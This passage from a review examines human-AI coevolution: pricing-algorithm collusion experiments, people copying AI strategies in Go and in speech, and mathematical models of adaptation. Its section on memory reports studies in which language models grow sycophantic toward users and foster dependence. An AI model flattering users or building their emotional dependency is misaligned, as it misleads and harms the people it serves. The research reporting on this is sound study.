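Werner also paired one person with two algorithms that punished for longer and could not be exploited. Prices were lower than with the original algorithm, which suggests that people find it hard to cooperate with a strategy they can't work out.

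### An algorithm that raised prices

A single algorithm had the opposite effect in the experiment reported in *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021). The 309 participants played in three-seller markets where each seller chose either a high or a low price. Each seller earned 800 if all chose the high price and 480 if all chose the low one, while a seller who alone chose the low price earned 1,440.

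In half of the markets, an algorithm played for one seller. It chose the high price in the first round. In each later round, its chance of choosing the high price equaled the share of the other two sellers who had chosen it in the previous round. The researchers wrote this rule, and it never changed. The table shows how often sellers, including the algorithm, chose the high price in rounds 6 to 19 of each game.

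| Sellers | Did people know who was playing? | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | No | 12% | 22% | 22% |
| Two people and an algorithm | No | 11% | 40% | 51% |
| Three people | Yes | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| Two people and an algorithm | Yes | 16% | 30% | 38% |

Over the three games, the algorithm significantly increased cooperation only when people did not know whether an algorithm was present. Knowing about it made no significant difference in itself, but with four sessions per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In games 2 and 3, cooperation was lower when people knew about the algorithm, which is consistent with a machine penalty.

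The algorithms' rules probably explain much of the difference from Werner's result. When only one of the two people chooses the high price, Normann and Sternberg's algorithm also chooses it half the time, while Werner's always punishes. But Werner's market also had more prices to choose from, which makes coordination harder.

The more forgiving rule helped the sellers as a group but hurt the one using it. That seller earned significantly less than its rivals because it earned nothing whenever it chose the high price and a rival didn't. No seller would therefore want to adopt the rule first.

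### When people choose whether to use the algorithm

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let people make this choice in two-seller markets with Werner's algorithm, which again did not learn during play. Of the 300 participants, 100 set their own prices, 100 could hand all pricing to the algorithm at the start of each game, and 100 could ask it for recommendations they were free to override.

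The option to hand pricing over to the algorithm raised prices in the first game. By the fifth game, however, access to the algorithm had lowered them. The average price in that game was 3.12 among people without the algorithm, about 2.7 among those who could hand over pricing, and about 2.2 among those who could get its recommendations.

The next table shows what people who could hand over pricing earned per round, averaged over all five games.

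| | Rival used the algorithm | Rival set their own prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the algorithm** | 120 | 57 |
| **Set their own prices** | 95 | 50 |

People earned more on average by using the algorithm, whatever their rival did, yet fewer used it as the games went on. One reason was that rivals undercut it. In 35% of the markets with one person and one algorithm, the person repeatedly cut the price and then charged 1 to reset cooperation. People who used the algorithm earned 21 points a round in markets where this happened and 90 in the other markets with one person and one algorithm.

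Normann and colleagues conclude that people undercut the algorithm because they wanted to outperform their rivals. The participants had practised against it, and the instructions described its performance, so they had reason to know that cooperation paid better. But Duffy and colleagues found that people made costly mistakes against a computer even when nobody else's earnings were at stake, so a desire to outperform rivals may not fully explain the undercutting.

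Recommendations failed for a different reason. After a price cut, the algorithm recommended a price of 1 until both sellers charged it, but people charged more than this 32 to 43% of the time. This prolonged the punishment, sometimes to 21 rounds. People don't simply ignore such advice, though. *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* (Hunold and Werner, 2025) also found that sellers took non-binding recommendations into account when setting prices.

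The algorithm's rule stayed the same, but the number of people using it changed in response to how others treated it. This resembles coevolution at the level of the market, although people did all the adapting.

### If the algorithms could respond

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) is a theoretical study of what happens when a person replaces one of N algorithms that are colluding in equilibrium. In its model, the person uses a "no-regret" strategy, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices the rivals actually charged.

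If the replaced algorithm earned no more than the median profit, the average price falls to at most (1 + ln N)/N of the maximum. This limit is 70% with three sellers, 33% with ten and 6% with 100. In a large market, a typical seller gets only a small share of the profits. If prices stayed high after the switch, a no-regret seller would earn much more than that share by undercutting the others. Switching would then have been profitable, so the algorithms could not have been in equilibrium.

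This limit no longer applies if the algorithms can tell which sellers have switched and change their own strategies. Prices can then stay high with any number of sellers. Results from algorithms with fixed strategies could therefore understate how stable collusion would be in practice.

The assumption about people is also doubtful. In Werner's two-seller markets, a person who always charged 4 earned 120 a round, but would have earned 180 by charging 3 against the same rival prices. By this definition, the 61% who always charged 4 had high regret, even though they had found the most profitable strategy.

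*Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* examines markets where one algorithm learns and its rival follows a simple fixed rule. The learner could reach full cooperation, but when the products were very similar, the sellers fell into cycles of aggressive price cuts. A person with predictable habits might affect a learning algorithm similarly, but both sellers in this study were programs.

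### Evidence from real markets

Recent evidence from Amazon does not show a general rise in prices. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* describes a study by Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao, who repeatedly ran nearly 2,400 product searches. They found that prices fall in categories where algorithmic pricing is widespread and shoppers consider fewer options. The study compares product categories rather than human and algorithmic sellers of the same product, so it can't show how those sellers respond to each other.

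According to Normann and colleagues, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that German petrol stations in two-station markets had significantly higher profit margins when both used an algorithm, but about the same margins as under human pricing when only one did. This matches Werner's results for two sellers. However, Assad and colleagues could not observe the algorithms, and similar average margins don't mean that people behaved as they would have with a human rival. In Werner's experiment, the average was similar even though some people cooperated with the algorithm and others exploited it.

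## Do people and AI become more alike, and does the change last?

Two players can cooperate equally often for different reasons, so similar results don't show that they have become alike. Suppose a partner alternates between cooperating and defecting. A tit-for-tat player then cooperates half the time, and so does a player who tosses a coin every round. If the partner starts defecting in every round, the tit-for-tat player stops cooperating, while the coin-tosser still cooperates half the time.

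People and algorithms used different strategies to cooperate in the games that Kasberger and colleagues studied, and so did people and GPT-5.2 in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. To find out whether the two sides are becoming more similar, researchers would have to compare how each responds to the same situations early in the interaction and again later.

### Three routes to similarity

People and AI can become more alike in three ways. The simplest is imitation, as when a person picks up an AI's habits or a company trains an AI on people's choices. The second is shared incentives. If one strategy works best, a person and an AI may each discover it without copying the other. The third is rewarded agreement. People tend to rate an AI more highly when it agrees with them, so training on their ratings can produce sycophancy, in which the AI adopts whatever view its user holds.

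| Route | Who changes | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The side that copies | Vary at random what the other side does, then test the copier alone on new material |
| Shared incentives | Both, separately | Let each side learn without contact and see whether they end up alike anyway |
| Rewarded agreement | The AI | Ask the AI the same question with and without the user's history |

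All three differ from settling. Researchers check whether behaviour has settled by comparing each side with its own past, and whether the two sides have grown alike by measuring the gap between them at two or more times. Suppose a person gives a proposal 80 points out of 100 and a chatbot gives it 50. A month later, the chatbot has a record of the person's opinions and gives the proposal 75, while the person still gives it 80. The gap has fallen from 30 points to 5, although only the chatbot has changed. If both repeat these scores for a year, they have settled without becoming identical.

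How the similarity arises also affects how long it lasts. If it comes from the chatbot's record of the user, it can disappear as soon as someone deletes the record. A habit that a person learned from an AI may continue after the AI is gone.

### A small error passes through an AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) followed an error from people to an AI and on to other people. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half were happier, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

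The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It classified new sets as "more sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the error because people's answers were unreliable, matching the truth only 63% of the time. In the extreme case where the answers have nothing to do with the faces but 53% of them are "more sad", a network can do no better than always output "more sad", which matches 53% of the answers. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random answers with this slight lean, and it did output "more sad" every time. They trained another on accurate answers with the same lean, and it output "more sad" only 53% of the time.

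In the last stage, new participants judged 150 sets alone and then 300 more with a second opinion. On each of those 300, they answered, saw the second opinion, and could then change their answer. Each row of the table describes a different group of 50 people. The last two columns show the share of "more sad" answers before participants saw the second opinion on that set.

| Real source of second opinion | What people were told | Changed answer after disagreement | First block | Last block |
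|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 17% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11% | 51.5% on average | No significant trend |

In the first group, people's answers moved from almost 15 points below the network's rate to about 4 points below it. Their answers averaged 56.3% over all blocks, compared with 49.9% when they had worked alone, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations, which is usually considered large. Participants answered each set before seeing the network's opinion on it, so they must have picked up its general tendency.

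Both the actual source of the advice and its label mattered. People changed their answers much more often when they believed the advice came from an AI, whether or not it did. Although believing they were dealing with an AI increased imitation here, the same belief usually makes people less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

Glickman and Sharot describe their result as a feedback loop, but their experiment covers only one pass around it. Different people took part at each stage, and the researchers did not retrain the network on the answers it had influenced. A second pass might have increased the error further. But participants who worked alone largely corrected their initial lean towards "more sad" after the first block, which would tend to weaken the loop.

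People can also become more accurate by working with an AI. In another experiment, participants estimated what share of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Working with an algorithm that overestimated the share by 25 points increased their average overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were about equally strong.

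Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. Participants had to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing these images and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change. Participants chose the second time soon after seeing the images, and Glickman and Sharot say more research is needed to find out whether such effects last.

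### Keeping a strategy after the machine has gone

A strategy can outlast the people who first learned it if they pass it on. Two experiments tested whether people pass on what they learn from a machine, with different results.

In the first, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues gave 177 people a series of puzzles. Participants had 15 seconds to choose eight moves through a network, where each move gained or lost points. People tend to avoid a large loss even when it leads to larger gains, so the researchers built an algorithm with the opposite tendency. They tuned it to score about as well as a person overall, so this is another case of people and AI getting similar results with different strategies.

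Players attempted each puzzle in chains of eight, and each first watched the previous player's solution. In half of the chains, the algorithm played second. In puzzles where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person who played right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than people in the all-human chains. The next person scored about 13 points more, a difference that was no longer statistically significant, and the advantage was gone from the fifth player onwards.

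When solutions had the same score, people copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from another person. Prejudice against machines can't explain this, because they didn't know which they were watching. Large losses may have put them off, since people in the all-human chains also copied less from solutions that included such losses.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the second experiment, which had 1,155 participants and a similar task. Accepting early losses let players reach moves worth 400 points each. The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were machines that had learned to accept the early losses.

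In 9 of these 15 populations, people were still using the machines' strategy in the last generation. In the other six, the strategy reached the second generation but later died out. In the all-human populations, only one of 600 people discovered it. Having the same incentives and the same best strategy as the machines was therefore not enough to make people play like them.

The results probably differ partly because learners in the later experiment could choose whom to copy. They saw the average scores of five randomly drawn players from the previous generation, and 90% of the first learners picked a machine. In the earlier experiment, one person who abandoned the strategy could end it for everyone later in the chain. In the later experiment, even if only one of the eight players in a generation still used the strategy, each learner would have a 5 in 8 chance of seeing that player's score.

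The strategy's advantage was also easier to recognise, because no other strategy could earn more than 2,000 points. In simulations, Brinkmann and colleagues found that machines made a lasting difference when learners copied high scorers but not when they copied someone at random. The machines had finished learning before people saw them play, so here too only the people adapted.

### Go players after AlphaGo

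Long-term evidence from the game of Go helps separate convergence due to imitation from convergence due to shared incentives. Brinkmann and colleagues' 2022 paper describes research that replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself. The more recent the games were, the more often the program agreed with the human moves. For most of those centuries, neither side could have copied the other, so both were probably finding moves that win. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, when such programs became publicly available, which is consistent with players beginning to imitate them.

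*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's choice. The quality of human play changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016.

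Players also became more original, departing from all previously recorded games at an earlier move. The first original move in a game scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index before the new programs, but only 0.09 points lower afterwards.

Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves, but several findings are hard to explain that way. Quality rose even among the 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although almost every game has reached a new position by move 21. Players also made better moves right after an opponent had departed from the program's recommendations.

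These results suggest that players learned general principles as well as particular moves. But KataGo scored every move, so the index partly measures how closely players' judgement matches the program's. A player can reject KataGo's top-rated move and still pick another that it rates highly.

*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone that the programs caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did.

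Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a smaller effect on the first two moves of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The variety of openings increased moderately after AlphaGo. The mix changed sharply in 2018, but by the most recent years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. Beheim calls this a modest and short-lived disruption.

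However, his measure compares each year with the one before, so it would also have spiked and then fallen if players had adopted new openings in 2018 and used them ever since. The fall shows that openings settled after the change, but not whether players returned to their old ones. Two moves also leave less room for originality than the 60 that Shin and colleagues studied, so the two findings are compatible.

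### Words that people pick up from chatbots

Chatbots use certain words unusually often, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that people used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts added to the medical database PubMed in 2024. A model may have produced the wording of those abstracts, so they don't show that the researchers themselves write more like an AI. Unscripted speech is better evidence because speakers have to find their own words.

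Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched more than 737,000 hours of podcast conversation for words that ChatGPT favours. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had changed similarly before its release. In science and technology podcasts, 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, although the evidence was strong for only 13 of these.

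Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to about 15% below the estimate. By then the public had started to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and a newer model had become free to use, so speakers may have avoided the word or encountered it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. Some habits that people learn from an AI can therefore fade or even reverse while others persist.

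Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar but weaker pattern in 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. On a weighted average, 20 words associated with AI became about 23% more common after 2022, while their synonyms hardly changed. "Delve" rose by 47%, from roughly 32 uses to 47, but the increase was not statistically significant. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so some of the change could be due to differences in who was speaking. Anderson and colleagues say it is still an open question whether AI caused the shift.

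People can quickly start to imitate a chatbot's word choices. In a controlled experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". In their own spoken descriptions, people used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot and still used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. The chatbot's synonym was chosen at random, so it must have caused the difference, but three minutes is too short to show that the change is permanent.

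*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites evidence that chatbots overuse certain words because of the training stage in which people rate the models' answers. If so, one group of people influenced the models, and a much larger group then picked up those words from them. The podcast studies don't show whether this larger group's speech changed later models.

### Does memory make an AI agree with its user?

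An AI that remembers its user knows more of the user's views that it could agree with. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students each hold one continuous two-week conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then compared how several models answered when given a student's conversation, a short profile summarising it, or neither.

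The first test used stories in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Another model judged whether each answer told the person they had done anything wrong. When the models had a profile of the user, overly agreeable answers increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, they increased by 25% with the full conversation but did not change significantly with the profile. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either the profile or the conversation, so memory does not always make a model more sycophantic.

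Mirroring the user can't explain all of the increase in agreeableness. Llama became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 9%, after an artificial conversation that contained no information about the user.

In the second test, which measured mirroring more directly, students rated how well explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Ratings rose by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only where the model could infer the student's politics from the conversation. GPT-4.1 Mini described students' views at least somewhat accurately for 71% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%.

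A longer record can therefore make an AI more like its user by giving it more evidence of what the user thinks. But Jain and colleagues measured only how the models changed, so their experiment would not have detected whether students' views also moved towards the models'.

### Does thinking change, or only behaviour with the AI?

People may go along with an AI while they are using it and then return to their old habits. If their thinking has changed, the change should also appear when they work on new problems without the AI, and preferably they should be able to explain it. The later experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues comes closest to this standard. In populations that had started with machines, about 30 to 50% of the people in each later generation wrote that they had deliberately accepted losses. Almost no one in the all-human populations did. Most of those who reported accepting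 losses had never seen a machine play and had learned the idea from other people, although this all happened within one experiment.

Interaction with an AI can also affect how people treat each other. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and to repair a conflict with another person. The answers also made people trust and depend on the AI more.

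Claims that AI weakens people's thinking in general go well beyond the evidence. The best-known study, by Kosmyna and colleagues, followed 54 adults through three 20-minute essay-writing sessions over four months. Some wrote with a language model, some with a search engine and some without help. Those who used the language model were worse at quoting from their essays right afterwards. Recordings of their brains' electrical activity as they wrote also showed weaker connections between regions.

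Both results have a simpler explanation than a lasting decline. People remember less of a text they only partly wrote, and their brains may be less active because the model is doing some of the work. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) explores how a long-run decline could occur, but it treats irreversible decline as an open question and says that the study does not establish permanent damage.

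In the most relevant part of the study, people switched conditions, and some who had used the language model had to write without it. Only 18 of the 54 participants volunteered for this part. With so few people, a lasting effect would be hard to distinguish from individual differences or from the difficulty of adjusting to an unfamiliar way of working.

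## Can existing models predict which outcome will occur?

Most experiments with people last an hour or two, so they can't show where years of interaction with an AI would lead. Mathematical models can cover longer periods, but a model predicts an outcome only if it specifies in advance what will happen under given conditions, so that a different result would count against it.

### A simulation that forecasts cooperation with Claude

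The revised paper by Doreswamy and Horstmanshof includes SOHAI-Chess, a web application that simulates a person and an AI playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Hawk-Dove and the war of attrition. The games are set in health policy and regulation, and the simulated AI can represent ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The software represents each side by a set of trait values, without involving a real person or language model.

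The person has 14 traits, taken from the researchers' earlier review of eight papers on decision-making in health services. Each trait's default value is the share of those papers that mention it. The table shows six of the traits.

| Human trait | Papers that mention it | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| Expertise | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |
| Morality | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| Cognitive bias | 3 of 8 | 0.38 |
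| Compassion | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Adaptation | 1 of 8 | 0.13 |

These values measure how often researchers write about a trait, which is weak evidence of how strongly people have it. If a ninth paper mentioned adaptation, the default would rise from 0.13 to 0.22 without any change in how adaptable people are. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof call adaptation a key trait in interactions with AI, but this method gives it the lowest value of the 14. The software also makes the person adapt quickly at first and then level off, so their behaviour settles by design.

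The AI in the model has six traits: cooperation, memory depth, learning, cost tolerance, autonomy and capability. The defaults for cooperation, memory depth and cost tolerance draw on published studies, and capability comes from two benchmarks. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof could not measure learning or autonomy from the literature, so they assumed values based on what the companies had published about design and training. They cite OpenAI's training paper for Claude and Anthropic's for ChatGPT, probably by mistake. The model therefore relies on an assumption about how the AI learns, which is half of any account of two-way adaptation.

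With the default values, the simulation forecasts cooperation with Claude in all three games. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof attribute this to Claude's relatively high cooperation value and moderate autonomy, which they say reflect its design as a collaborative tool. They also assume that escalation costs more when the AI is more capable, so raising Claude's capability makes the forecast even more cooperative. The payoff equations are in the software and not in the paper, but the effect is easy to see in Hawk-Dove. The share of Hawks in equilibrium is V/C, so any assumption that raises the cost of a fight, C, reduces fighting.

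The opposite assumption is at least as plausible. A more capable AI might lose less in a fight and so have more reason to start one, in which case the forecast would be for less cooperation as capability increases.

The simulation is hard to contradict with observations because users can adjust every trait, and some combination of values could probably reproduce almost any result after the fact. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof note that its results are consistent with the current use of language models as decision-support tools. This is not an independent check, because Claude's trait values already reflect its design as a collaborative tool.

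The paper's conclusions also don't settle which outcome will occur. Its results show cooperation with Claude in Hawk-Dove, but its discussion concludes from the simulation that a mixture of cooperation and competition is likely. For the prisoner's dilemma, the paper still lists all three outcomes as possible.

To test the simulation, researchers would have to fix the trait values before predicting, for example, how often Claude and a group of health officials will cooperate over 50 rounds with stated payoffs. One cooperation value per model is unlikely to be enough, because in tests by Pal and colleagues, adding one sentence to the prompt stopped Claude Sonnet 4 from cooperating in the first round.

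### A model of rising and falling abilities

Jolakoski and colleagues model how AI might change people's thinking over decades. They use two kinds of ability, both on an IQ scale with an average of 100. Fluid intelligence, X, is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Crystallised intelligence, Y, is acquired knowledge and skill. Without AI, and with time in years, the two change as follows:

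dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

The negative terms pull each ability down more strongly as it rises, while the last term in each equation makes each ability support the other. These effects balance at about X = 88 and Y = 105, and both abilities return to these levels after a disturbance.

The capability of AI, Z, follows a third equation:

ε dZ/dt = Z(1 − Z/Z_max), where Z_max = K + 0.220X + 0.312Y

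Because ε is very small, Z reaches its ceiling, Z_max, almost at once. People influence the AI by raising or lowering this ceiling, while K is the part that does not depend on them. The AI influences people by changing the four coefficients of X and Y in the first two equations. It adds ωH to each one, where ω is the largest possible change to that coefficient and H is the fraction that takes effect:

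H = R⁴ / (1 + R⁴)

R is the AI's capability divided by a combined score for the two human abilities. At the benchmark value of R = 0.54, 8% of the possible change takes effect, compared with 50% at R = 1.

The results depend on the signs and sizes of the ω values. For example, AI might weaken reasoning directly but also make reasoning contribute more to knowledge. If the second effect is smaller than the first, with both measured relative to the original coefficients, knowledge and reasoning both end up lower. If it is more than 1.89 times as large, both end up higher. In between, knowledge rises and reasoning falls.

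A stable state can disappear if AI strongly weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge. Knowledge then falls, which weakens reasoning and reduces knowledge further. If the largest possible reduction is 1.5 times the original coefficient, the stable state is lost when K reaches about 12. At that value, it meets an unstable state at about X = 51 and Y = 33 and both disappear, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation.

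The AI's capability, Z, has fallen from 52 at the baseline to about 33 at this point, because its ceiling depends partly on human abilities. But people's combined score has fallen further, from 96 to 36, so R has risen to 0.93 and AI has reduced the contribution of reasoning to knowledge by about 64%. The collapse therefore relies on the assumption that AI's influence depends on its capability relative to people's.

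The abilities can oscillate only if AI makes knowledge hinder reasoning instead of supporting it, and reasoning reinforces itself. Better reasoning then builds knowledge, which suppresses reasoning, and knowledge fades until reasoning recovers. In Jolakoski and colleagues' example, one cycle takes 31.5 years, and fluid intelligence varies between 9 and 43. They treat scores from 40 to 140 as interpretable, and a search within that range, with AI effects of up to twice the original coefficients, found no cycles. Crystallised intelligence is also below 40 when the stable state disappears, so both the cycles and the loss of the stable state occur at least partly outside the interpretable range.

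The next table shows where the parts of the model come from.

| Part of the model | Basis |
|---|---|
| Form of the equations for people | Earlier research on ageing |
| Coefficients without AI | Chosen to fit an illustrative path from age 20 to 60 |
| AI's capability relative to people's | A frontier model's benchmark scores, which the researchers sorted into two abilities |
| Shape of H | Chosen to make the effect slow at first, then rapid, then level |
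| Signs and sizes of the ω values | Varied to explore what could happen |

Jolakoski and colleagues did not fit their model to records of people using AI over many years, because they know of no such records. Their results also depend heavily on some of their choices. For example, leaving out two scores for the AI's long-term memory raises the benchmark R from 0.54 to 0.72. The threshold for collapse depends on how much knowledge people would retain without help from reasoning, which research on ageing has not established.

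A randomised trial that they cite shows why nobody can assume that AI's effect will be positive or negative. Nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with or without help from GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did about 48% better in practice than those without AI, but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A version with safeguards for learning improved practice results even more, without a significant loss in the exam. Their model can represent either result but can't predict which product will lead to it.

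Neither side in this model chooses a move or earns a payoff, so the model can show whether human abilities stabilize, but not whether a person and an AI will cooperate or fight.

### A theory in which relationships always improve

Zhou, Luo and Chen (2026), in *Human-AI Coevolution Dynamics*, model the relationship between a person and a chatbot using four quantities: emotion, relationship (which includes trust and intimacy), memory and consistency of personality. They state eight "theorems" without proof, so these are better understood as hypotheses. One is that relationships settle into stable patterns. Another is that "social cognitive energy", a weighted sum of the four quantities that is meant to measure instability, falls over time.

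Zhou and colleagues tested these ideas on 2,400 conversations from a Chinese dialogue collection. The conversations contained about 14,700 turns, or roughly six each, which is very short for testing a theory of long-term relationships. In describing the data, they do not say whether either speaker was an AI. Language models estimated trust and intimacy from the text, and nobody asked the speakers how they felt.

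Under the first theorem, emotion should persist least, then relationship, then memory, with personality persisting most. The measured stability scores were 0.866 for emotion, 1.000 for relationship, 0.946 for memory and 0.983 for personality. Relationship was therefore the most stable, when it should have been the second least stable. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless present the result as support for their theory, because emotion changed fastest.

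They also report that conversations with lower energy had higher "social intelligence" (correlation −0.39). They calculated both measures partly from the same estimates of the relationship, so the measures could be correlated even if the theory were wrong. The printed formula for energy also gives trust a positive weight, so energy would rise with trust, contrary to the theory, unless the researchers reversed some of the inputs.

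The measure of social intelligence includes growth in emotional dependency. A chatbot that made its user more dependent would therefore score higher, although the user might be worse off.

The theory predicts that energy falls in every long-term interaction, so it rules out a relationship that keeps getting worse. Evidence could contradict this, for example if researchers followed people and chatbots for months and found lasting deterioration. But the theory doesn't predict how different rewards or memory lengths would change the outcome.

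### Strategies that spread by copying

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof favour evolutionary game theory because it does not assume that players are rational. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* also turns to it, since people and AI may not reason in similar ways. But evolutionary models need an assumption of their own, about how strategies spread. In the standard version, the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the average:

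dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of players using strategy i, πᵢ is that strategy's average payoff, and π̄ is the population's average payoff. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes the equation as linking a game's payoffs to how its strategies spread.

In one example, a population plays the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.8, and each player either uses tit-for-tat or always defects. If half use tit-for-tat, those players average 9.5 points per game and the defectors average 7, so tit-for-tat spreads. The two strategies earn the same when one player in seven (14%) uses tit-for-tat, and below that share defection takes over.

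People and AI systems can have different strategies and roles, so modeling them as one population may not be enough. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) uses two populations, in which players meet only members of the other one. It runs 1,000 simulations from random starting mixes of strategies to show how often each outcome occurs.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, let x be the share of people who play tit-for-tat and y the share of AI systems that do. The equations become

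dx/dt = x(1 − x)(7y − 1)

dy/dt = k · y(1 − y)(7x − 1)

where k is how many times faster strategies change among AI systems than among people. Suppose 5% of people and 50% of AI systems start with tit-for-tat. It spreads among people, because enough AI systems reciprocate, but declines among AI systems, because too few people do. If the human share reaches 14% before the AI share falls to 14%, cooperation takes over in both populations. Otherwise, defection does.

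Solving the equations gives cooperation if k is below about 4.6 and defection if k is higher, even with the same payoffs, strategies and starting shares. Even in this simple model, predicting the outcome requires knowing how fast each side changes, as well as what it remembers and how it is rewarded.

In other models, the AI's strategy is fixed. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) models a game in which proposers offer a share of some money and receivers accept only if the offer meets their minimum. The "Samaritan" AI agents always make fair offers as proposers and accept only fair offers as receivers. People decide whether to switch strategies by comparing their payoffs with those of others in the same role, including the AI agents.

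AI agents with fixed behavior can change which choices earn people the most money. Suppose a proposer offers a receiver either half of a sum of money, which is fair, or a tenth, which is unfair, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. A fair proposer keeps 50%, while an unfair proposer keeps 90% but only if the receiver accepts. Fair offers therefore earn more on average if over 44% of receivers reject unfair ones, even if all of those receivers are AI agents. The model assumes that only the people adapt.

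*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) says such fixed agents are useful for building intuition but "far from the complexity of current autonomous agents". It also calls the connection between short experiments and long-term evolutionary models an open problem. The laws and norms that govern AI are changing too, which could alter the payoffs while people and AI are still adapting.

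### One person and one product are not populations

The replicator equation poorly describes one person using one AI product, because neither has a population of strategies that become more common when they earn more. A person facing an AI that doesn't change its strategy may look for the best reply instead of copying it, and a language model's strategy doesn't become more common because it scores points in a conversation. Even retraining depends on many users and on what the company rewards, not just on the model's interactions with this person.

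The equation can sometimes describe how one player learns, with xᵢ as the probability that the player uses strategy i. Some simple forms of learning from rewards follow the equation on average. But most people in Griessinger and colleagues' experiment used beliefs about their opponent, and the strategies Q-learners end up with can depend on how they explored. Researchers therefore have to show that a player's learning follows the equation before they use it to predict what that player will do.

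Evolutionary models work better when many people can see how well different strategies do and switch between them. In Brinkmann and colleagues' later experiment, for example, learners could see other players' scores and choose whom to copy. Evolutionary models also suit competition between AI products. If users leave products that serve them badly, the remaining products will increasingly be the ones users prefer, even if no individual AI model learns anything.

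*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the replicator equation to calculate which of three types of agent, all based on the language model Kimi-K2, would spread. The researchers measured how much each type earned against every other type, which is better than assuming the payoffs. The result predicts the market only if users choose agents for their earnings in these games. Users might instead choose agents that are cheap, convenient or flattering, and selection would then favour those qualities.

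The strategy that earns more does not always spread, even when people can choose freely. In the pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues, people who used the algorithm earned more on average, so the replicator equation would have predicted that its use would grow, but it declined.

### What a predictive model would need to measure

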